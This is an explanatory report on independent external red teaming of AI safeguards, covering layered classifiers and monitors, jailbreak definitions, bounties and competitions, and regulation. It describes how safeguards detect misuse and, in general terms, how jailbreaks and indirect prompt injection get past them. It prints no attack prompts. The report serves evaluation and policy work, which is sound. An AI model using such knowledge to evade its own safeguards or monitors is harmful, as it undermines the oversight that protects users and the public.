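# Independent external red teaming of AI safeguards: who tests, with what resources and which tools

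## What is tested, and who counts as external or independent

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use protections called safeguards to try to stop people from using those models to make weapons, break into computers or do other serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes safeguards as "technical interventions" that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. A red team is a group that attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In external red teaming of safeguards, people who do not work for the developer try to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards, and tell the developer what worked.

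The largest developers now describe such tests in their system cards, the safety documents they publish alongside a new model. "Outside testing" in these documents can mean several things. The testers may have been government researchers who chose their own questions, or contractors who worked through a list of tasks from the developer. They may have attacked the finished product or done a different kind of test, measuring what the model can do with its protections switched off.

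### One request, several safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards in enough detail to trace a request through them. For example, a person with an ordinary account might ask Astra to write code that exploits an unpatched flaw in a web browser.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains Astra to decline requests like this one, including adversarial versions of them. If that training works, the user gets a refusal.

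If the model starts to answer anyway, classifiers can still stop it. These are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces words. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a second check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it resume. Every conversation also passes through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies identifies which kind of threat the answer falls under and blocks it if it is high-risk.

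If the exploit code gets through all of that, OpenAI also looks for misuse afterwards across a user's whole activity. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then apply stricter refusals, cut off the sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. This layer catches patterns that no single message would show, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. A red team may never encounter it, because a developer has little reason to ban people it has asked to attack the model.

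Anthropic relies on a similar stack for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that no layer is perfect alone but that the combination makes misuse very difficult. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, when a classifier flags a request in the company's apps, the request passes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. A tester who gets a fluent answer therefore hasn't necessarily bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

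Layers of safeguards help only if they fail on different inputs, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, and each such block is a false positive. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. A test that counts only the attacks a system stopped does not measure these false positives.

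Test results depend heavily on which layers were running. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the system card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests covered the model alone, without the production classifiers, so they understate the defenses an attacker would face. However, the comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had generated the attacks to beat its earlier models.

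### Jailbreaks, universal and task-specific

A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly in one part of its card, for prompts that defeat refusal training, while Anthropic includes custom software built around the model and pipelines of several AI agents. The wider sense suits a layered system better, because an attacker gains nothing from a prompt that gets past refusal training if a classifier then blocks it.

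Jailbreaks differ most in how many requests they work on. Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to reveal the endings of detective novels. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to reveal the ending of one novel but fails on every other, so the user has to start again for each book. A universal jailbreak works for any title, which in effect removes the rule.

Developers define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks, while OpenAI's definition requires success across "many" prohibited requests without a redesign for each. A technique that worked on half of a developer's forbidden tasks might count under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a claim that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless the developer also gives its threshold.

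Both companies worry more about universal jailbreaks. For biological weapons, OpenAI's reason is that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one bad answer would do limited damage. That argument is weaker where a single output is dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accounts for such cases by letting assessors raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable technique if it uncovers, for example, a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

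An episode in June 2026 showed how much this distinction can matter. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor and said that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a comparison with weaker models is the right sort of evidence. The bypass was real, and the comparison helps show whether it gave an attacker anything they could not get elsewhere.

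### Testing safeguards is not testing capabilities

A capability test measures what the model itself can do. Testers usually turn the safeguards off, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. For some of these tests, developers supply a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get at those capabilities when the safeguards are on.

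Anthropic's release illustrates the difference between testing capability and testing safeguards, because the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could run code of its choosing on more than half of the targets. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on the same benchmark, after an average of 27 turns of work. Only the Fable 5 result measures safeguards, and it is not a red-team result, because it comes from a standard benchmark run in which nobody was trying to hide the purpose of the work.

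The two kinds of test depend on each other. If a model cannot do a task, a tester may mistake its failure for a block by the safeguards. Anthropic therefore built its red-team tasks so that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. If Fable 5 fails one of these tasks, the safeguards are the likely cause.

Outside testers may measure a model's capabilities, test its safeguards, or do both. The AI Security Institute measured Mythos 5's hacking skills on simulated networks and, separately, attacked Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI reports that in testing by the security lab Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 34 for its predecessor. That test did not measure whether a criminal could get Astra to do the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards. The protected configuration refused 82.9%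 of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey and proposal on outside assessment of AI companies, finds that existing assessments deal mostly with capabilities, and increasingly with a model's own tendencies, such as deception, but give comparatively little attention to platform-level controls. A statement that outsiders "evaluated" a model therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone attacked its safeguards.

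### In-house, contracted, independent

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common classification of evaluations by who conducts them. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent evaluators. Longpre and colleagues credit third-party evaluation with a larger pool of people, wider expertise, a quick response to new problems and freedom from conflicts of interest. They complain that policy discussion focuses on pre-release tests by staff and contractors and overlooks third-party evaluation.

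The everyday words "external" and "independent" do not match this scale exactly. An external tester does not work for the developer. A tester is independent to the extent that the developer does not decide the scope, methods or conclusions. A tester can easily have one of these properties without much of the other.

OpenAI's card for Astra describes "third party" red teaming in which four private organisations that have longstanding relationships with OpenAI tested for jailbreaks. They are external, but OpenAI engaged them, gave them access through a special testing interface, and graded the severity of any jailbreak against its own policies and a benchmark it had picked. On the scale in *FLARE-AI*, this looks like second-party work. It may still be very good work. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them and had learned OpenAI's systems over several launches,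 advantages that a stranger with a public account would not have had.

The external testers of Fable 5's safeguards had different degrees of independence. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute the launch version of the safeguards for open-ended testing "at their discretion", so the institute chose what to attack and how. Anthropic directed several private testers to example tasks that it wanted to be sure the safeguards blocked. Both groups are external, and the institute is plainly the more independent. It is not completely independent, because it needed Anthropic's cooperation to get access and its interim findings appeared in Anthropic's document. Rival developers can also be external testers, as when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems.

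According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for independent external assessors under certain conditions. The paper describes structural independence as a process designed so that assessors can examine a system with "sufficient independence" from its developer. How much independence is sufficient remains unsettled. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power to do the work, which limits the choice of assessors.

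### Where the practice came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century and then to the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War. The name dates from at least the 1960s, when, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), American planners used a red team to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team to represent the United States. Computer security later adopted the method and the colour names. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended the method for AI. Its definition allows a red team to consist of the organisation's own members, so the term alone does not mean that the testers are external.

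*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should treat their work as a branch of computer security red teaming, partly because they tend to neglect the parts of a system that are not AI. This matters for testing safeguards because those parts include account checks and access rules.

In 2023, AI companies publicly promised outside testing as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to internal and external red teaming, covering risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The fourth was to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for instance through bug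 bounties, which pay for each valid find.

Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies complied. Wang and colleagues checked by scoring all sixteen on what they had published by the end of 2024, and the average across the eight commitments was 53%. Because the scores are based only on companies' own disclosures, a company with a low score may have acted without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues also found much of the commitments' wording too vague to show what would count as compliance.

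### Three questions to ask

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists many questions for anyone planning a red-team exercise, including what is under test, which threat it represents and what counts as success. A reader can assess much of a claim that outsiders tested a model by asking three questions.

Control of the work depends on who picked the tasks, who judged the results and who decided what to publish. As the Astra card shows, the label "third party" does not settle who had that control.

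Testers' resources include time, people, money and access. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its own automated red teaming of Astra used about 200,000 GPU hours, with access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies. Its account of the four private organisations' testing gives no hours, head count or budget. The in-house searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, which OpenAI then mitigated. The four organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. Taken alone, the external result would make the safeguards look stronger than OpenAI's own evidence suggests.

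Under OpenAI's criteria for the four organisations, a successful jailbreak had to elicit forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work well. This is a sensible test of danger, but a technique that produced some forbidden answers of poor quality could be recorded as a failure, even though a tester with a lower bar would have reported a success.

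## Deciding what the test has to show

Anyone who commissions a test has to settle the criteria for success, like OpenAI's for Astra, before testing starts. The commissioner usually starts from a policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. No experiment can show that a ban is wrong, so the commissioner first has to turn the policy into a claim about what the safeguards do that a red team could refute.

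The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out a five-step method. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute also published a template of questions for developers to answer as they go.

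### From a rule to a requirement

The AI Security Institute gives an example of the first step. It takes a typical line in a usage policy, "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", and rewrites it to require that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do this. Under the new wording, an attack launched with the model's help shows that the safeguards failed to meet the requirement, not just that a user broke a rule.

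The institute also advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. Without these details, the requirement is too strict to be useful, because a single success by anyone, on any budget, would violate it, and few if any safeguards would pass.

Suppose a developer defines the attacker as a criminal who can program but has never found a new software flaw, and who has one ordinary paid account, $1,000 and two weeks. The safeguards fail if this person gets the product to write working attack code for more than one of twenty flaws on a fixed list. The developer assumes that the attacker has not stolen the model and that nobody has published a working jailbreak.

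The numbers are invented, but a commissioner can use them all. The budget and the two weeks indicate how much money and time the red team needs. The list of twenty flaws separates a lucky answer from a technique that works on other tasks. The assumptions show when the result no longer holds. For example, the criminal no longer needs two weeks if a jailbreak appears on a public forum the day after the test.

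### Plan, evidence, reassessment, decision

In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it will actually use, which the institute sorts by purpose. System safeguards stop people who have access to the product from getting harmful help. One example is a classifier that blocks attack code. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the product at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The plan leaves out security against theft of the model, which is why the example above had to assume that no theft had happened. An outside tester can also use the list to identify which safeguards the test did not cover. If the list includes account bans but the developer exempted the red team from them, the result does not cover bans.

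The third step is to document evidence. It can come from red teaming the whole system or single components, from running the safeguards against existing sets of requests, or from automated attacks. The institute considers third parties important, either to gather evidence themselves or to assess the developer's evidence. Reviewing takes fewer resources, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's attacks may never learn about attacks the developer's staff didn't think of.

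The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because safeguards that were strong at launch can weaken as people invent new jailbreaks. In the fifth step, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written argument that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute sees value in having outsiders critique this argument and in publishing a version without sensitive details.

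The method leaves the verdict with the developer, but makes it easier to dispute because a critic can point to the assumption or piece of evidence that looks weak.

### Which harm, which product, which kind of task

The requirement has to name a harm precisely enough for a tester to attempt it, or something close to it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends writing "threat profiles" for this purpose. A profile identifies the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. One capability may need several profiles. For instance, a criminal gang and a government would make different use of a model that finds software flaws automatically.

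Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that the many academic papers on red teaming language models do not, as a whole, prioritise the right problems. They think testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles, and that testers should act as real attackers might.

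The commissioner also has to say which product the claim is about. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and how much AI access improves human performance, because each supports different conclusions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. A test of the company's chat app may therefore reveal little about the same model on a cloud provider's platform. NIST suggests testing at several levels, including the model without safeguards, the model with them, and the finished product. The difference between the first two results shows how much the safeguards contribute.

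Testers also choose between single answers and long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Single answers are easier to collect and score. However, serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and some safeguards act only once a pattern has built up. Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly all of its ExploitBench runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so a test that stopped after a few turns could have missed many of those blocks.

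Testers cannot carry out a real attack, so they use stand-in tasks. NIST recommends that a stand-in be at least as easy as causing the real harm, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. If a capable team fails at an easier task, that is some evidence that an attacker would fail at the real one, but failure at a harder task shows very little. However, testers have to estimate which task is easier, and NIST warns that performance on one task may not predict performance on another that looks similar.

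Finally, the commissioner has to define failure, including how many tasks a technique must unlock and how good the answers must be. The definition also needs a limit on false positives, or a product that refused every question about chemistry would pass.

### Why the pass mark comes first

A pass mark written before testing starts limits how far a developer and its critics can interpret the results to suit themselves. A week before launch, a red team might report three jailbreaks that each work only some of the time and produce answers of middling quality. Without a pass mark, the developer's staff would have every reason to call them minor, and the company's critics would have reasons to call them alarming. The pass mark also helps in designing the test, because a claim that safeguards hold for two weeks against a skilled attacker needs more than three days of testing to support it.

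Governments also have an interest in this. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, US officials "improvised" when they began to fear that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, an episode that led to the export controls of June 2026.

The hard part is deciding how much effort the safeguards must demand of an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, describes one way to do this, using a hypothetical developer. The developer's red team first estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, the team can test components separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", along with results from tests of the AI's dangerous capabilities and an analysis of likely attackers.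 The model calculates how far the required effort would deter real misuse and produces an estimate of risk, which the developer can compare with a limit set beforehand. After launch, the developer keeps the estimate up to date through a bounty programme for jailbreaks or continuous testing, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk rises too far.

This approach makes the reasoning explicit, but some of the data it needs is missing. Nobody knows precisely how many would-be attackers give up after a day of refusals, for example, and a calculation built on guesses can look more exact than it is. NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. It suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer estimates and the risk the developer anticipates in the real world, where attackers may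 keep finding ways around safeguards after release. The margin should be larger where the risk is more severe or less certain. A pass mark based partly on judgement is still useful because outsiders can see when a developer changes it.

### What official texts ask for

Four official texts are relevant to outside testing of safeguards, but only California's SB 53 binds AI developers directly. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, which is binding. NIST's guidance is voluntary and still a draft. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 instructs federal agencies, but cooperation by developers is voluntary.

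The NIST draft gives the most useful guidance for planning a red-team exercise. It recommends choosing testers for their ability to succeed at the task, considering their expertise, independence from the developer and any incentives that conflict with the goal. They should get a clearly defined task, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have. The draft also advises comparing the team's skills, time and resources with those of a relevant attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or breaking a complex task into parts. The developer should also record who the testers were and what time, access and resources they had. If it adds safeguards in response to their findings, it should consider testing again before release.

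Some of this responds to criticism of the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) had asked for subject experts on red teams and for tests in realistic deployment settings, and the second draft, which NIST published in January 2025, includes both. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry, *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*, still listed no final version.

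The EU text has more legal weight. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The more their case for release depends on these safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them. A company that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous can therefore do less safeguard testing than one that admits the danger and relies on classifiers.

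Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than another already judged safe, or the company searched early and found no one suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators must receive adequate access, information, computing power and time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Together, the passages on outside evaluators and jailbreak testing suggest that outsiders should attack the safeguards as well as measure capabilities. But the chapter doesn't state this outright, so a company could try to comply by having outsiders test capabilities and doing the jailbreaking in-house.

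The chapter comes closest to the institute's method in its reporting rules. Before release, a signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also describe the resources it gave outside evaluators, or have them report those resources to the office directly. These rules may influence companies that never sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate future global norms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already assesses eight companies against it, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China.

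California took a different route with SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the company must also describe third parties' involvement in a transparency report when it releases a new model. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

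None of this obliges a company to hire outside testers or to meet a particular standard. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee said the bill required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The group was campaigning against using the law as a national model, but its reading is consistent with the committee analysis.

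The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They must also design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions for mandatory licensing. It does not deal with safeguard testing, so an agency could learn from the classified process how dangerous a model's capabilities are without learning whether a criminal could reach them through the public product.

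### What companies have promised

SB 53 lets each company decide what goes in its safety framework, so the strength of the law depends on what companies write. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break.

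In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that another AI company already has. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework promises.

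Stelling and colleagues looked in developers' policies for paired thresholds, under which a measured rise in risk triggers a required, measurable level of protection. Such a threshold gives a test a pass mark fixed in advance. Every company scored below 25% on the preceding step, defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable conditions attached. Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. Someone commissioning a test will therefore often find no pass mark in the developer's policy that is precise enough to use.

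The policies are clearer about who makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) described the arrangements as of November 2025. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advised on whether safeguards were sufficient for deployment, but the company's leadership could reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw the process. Anthropic sent such decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. At Google DeepMind, governance councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. In all three cases, the company's own governing bodies judged whether the protection was adequate. The EU code also leaves that judgement to the company, but a signatory must tell the AI Office whether and how independent evaluators influenced it.

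### A proposal for comparable results

Even a well-designed test is hard to compare with another company's if the two used different tasks and definitions. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, addresses this problem for biological misuse with seven recommendations:

1. Developers should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless requests.
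2. They should report robustness in a standard form, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. They should judge the safeguards separately for each major way of deploying the model.
4. They should specify how requirements tighten as the model becomes more useful for biological harm, even within a single capability tier.
5. They should report how they reassess and update safeguards when new findings emerge.
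6. They should set up trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Where those programmes relax the restrictions on the model, they should add other oversight to compensate.

The second recommendation makes up for a weakness in the first. A shared benchmark gives every company the same requests, but attackers change their methods, and a fixed set of old attacks tends to make newer models look more robust than they are. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor had this problem. Standard reports of how hard it was for new attackers to bypass the safeguards would be more informative, provided that the companies also reported how much effort those attackers put in.

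GovAI also finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all of these and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A company could then earn a high level for its chat app and a low one for the same model on another platform.

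## Choosing the testers

Once a developer has written down its claim and its pass mark, somebody has to attack the safeguards. Developers have publicly used government institutes, contracted security firms, invited subject experts, bounties and open competitions. Some researchers also test models without being asked. These groups have different skills and answer to different people, so a test that relied on only one group probably missed weaknesses that another would have found.

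### Government institutes and contracted firms

A government institute pays its own staff and decides who works on a test, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Prominent examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The UK institute chose its own targets when it attacked Fable 5's safeguards. An institute can consult officials who know what real attackers are trying to do. It also sees several companies' models, so it can try a technique that worked on one model against another. But institutes have few staff for the number of models that companies release, and they concentrate on threats to national security. They are probably less likely to notice a safeguard that fails against routine fraud or in a language none of their testers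 speaks.

A partnership with an institute does not necessarily mean that its staff have attacked a product. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with both governments, including evaluations of model capabilities. The American work on adversarial testing aims to develop better methods, such as shared datasets and workflows. This work may improve later tests, but it provides no evidence about any safeguard Microsoft uses now.

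When a developer contracts a firm, it chooses and pays the testers. The developer gets people who attack AI systems for a living, can start at short notice and will keep the results confidential. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, is one such firm. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it runs private testing arenas for leading AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, using vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

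Contractors are good at finding weaknesses within the scope the developer sets, and they have little reason to look outside it. A team that has attacked the same company's safeguards over several launches works faster, but it may keep returning to the same ideas. Some firms sell defences as well as tests, which gives them a commercial interest in the results.

### Invited experts, and OpenAI's account of its campaigns

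A skilled jailbreaker may get a model to produce plausible biology but need a biologist to tell whether it is correct. Developers therefore invite subject experts, whom they select and usually pay, to judge how much an answer would help someone do harm. For OpenAI's o1 models, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. However, many subject experts have never tried to get past a safeguard, and a refusal that stops them may not stop a determined amateur with plenty of time.

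*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI designs external campaigns, starting with the choice of testers. OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most, using early test results, past policy problems and their expectations of the new model. They then recruit testers suited to those risks. For GPT-4 they gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 they looked more at misinformation and bias. They also consider candidates' education, age, gender, location and languages.

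Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the recruits will test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A later version lets testers attack the refusal training and some of the surrounding system, though it may lack account enforcement. Only the released product has every layer of safeguards, and the public can already use it by the time testers do.

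The instructions depend on what OpenAI wants to learn. To discover new risks, it gives testers a description of the model and lets them explore. For a more structured test, it specifies the areas to examine, the threats to consider and the format for reporting results. Some testers use the ordinary product, while others connect their own software to the model or use a special platform that shows several answers side by side. Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks a company policy, and turn some of the findings into automated tests to rerun on later models.

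Through this process, external testers found a category of requests that got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. However, OpenAI's own description explains how it designs a campaign, not how closely any particular campaign followed the design. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the benefits because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But in the process they describe, OpenAI sets the first priorities, picks the testers and interprets the findings. The testers can widen the scope once they join, but the campaign will miss any risk that OpenAI's staff overlooked and no tester raises.

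OpenAI's practice has changed since 2024. Its *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, calls current approaches to red teaming a bottleneck because they do not scale, and introduces a model that the company trained to find weaknesses automatically. This is a shift in emphasis, since the 2024 account had already recommended automation to save human testers for the most valuable work. OpenAI recruited a wide range of experts for GPT-4, but its use of four familiar organisations for outside jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra looks closer to contracting specialists.

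### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

In a bug bounty, the developer pays testers for results instead of time. The developer writes the rules, sets the rewards, and either invites participants or lets anyone try. Because most participants earn nothing, a developer can get thousands of hours of work for the price of a few successes. But it learns little from failed attempts, because someone who gives up after an hour rarely writes a report. The best testers may also stay away if they think they can't win the prize.

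Anthropic used both kinds of bounty to test its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company first ran an invitation-only programme on a prototype. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

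In February 2025 Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system, over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000.

The invited testers and the public attacked different versions of the system, so the results don't show that the public were better testers. The prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not reasonably have released it, and the public version was much less restrictive. The number of questions also differed. The two tests do show that thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak on one version were a poor guide to how long the next would last. Participants averaged about 16 hours each in the first test and 11 in the second,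 so neither test is strong evidence about an attacker who works full time for a month. Anthropic ran another bounty on Fable 5 in 2026.

### Gray Swan's competitions

An open competition is a bounty program with a fixed schedule and a leaderboard, and it often covers several companies' models at once. Gray Swan held its first in September and October 2024, with 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. In March 2025 it began a much larger one, the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judging partner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed, bringing the prize pool to $171,800.

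*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the UK institute, describes the month-long competition. Participants attacked AI agents, meaning models that can use tools to carry out tasks, without knowing which company's model they were facing. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a forbidden outcome, and released them in four weekly waves. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk and the goal was to obtain another patient's records. The tools were simulated, so nobody could do real damage.

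Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in thirty. According to Gray Swan (2025), success rates ranged from 1.47% of chats for the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. These low rates are not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one success and participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour.

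An automated system judged each attempt first, so participants saw at once whether they had succeeded. They could appeal its decisions, and experts at the UK institute reviewed the appeals by hand. The US institute joined as a second judge, although Gray Swan announced this only four days before the contest ended. Appeals mostly correct wrongly rejected attempts, because participants have no reason to contest a success that the judge wrongly allowed. The researchers later built a benchmark from the winning attacks by filtering them with a stricter automated judge and keeping a sample of 4,700.

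The prizes shaped what people looked for. Gray Swan rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a particular model in a particular way, and 161 people won money. The ten highest-ranked competitors won about $54,000, nearly a third of the total, and also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. The top five each finished with exactly 924 distinct breaks, probably because they had run out of things to break, so the organisers ranked them by speed. A contest like this can rank ordinary competitors well but be too easy to show what the best could do with more time.

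The results apply only partly to safeguards against misuse. In some scenarios the attacker was the user, as in misuse, and these direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. In others the attacker hid instructions in material that the agent would read while working for somebody else, a technique called indirect prompt injection, and these attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions. The rate for direct attacks is the relevant one for judging whether a criminal could get help from a chatbot. The combined rate would be misleading because it includes the indirect attacks.

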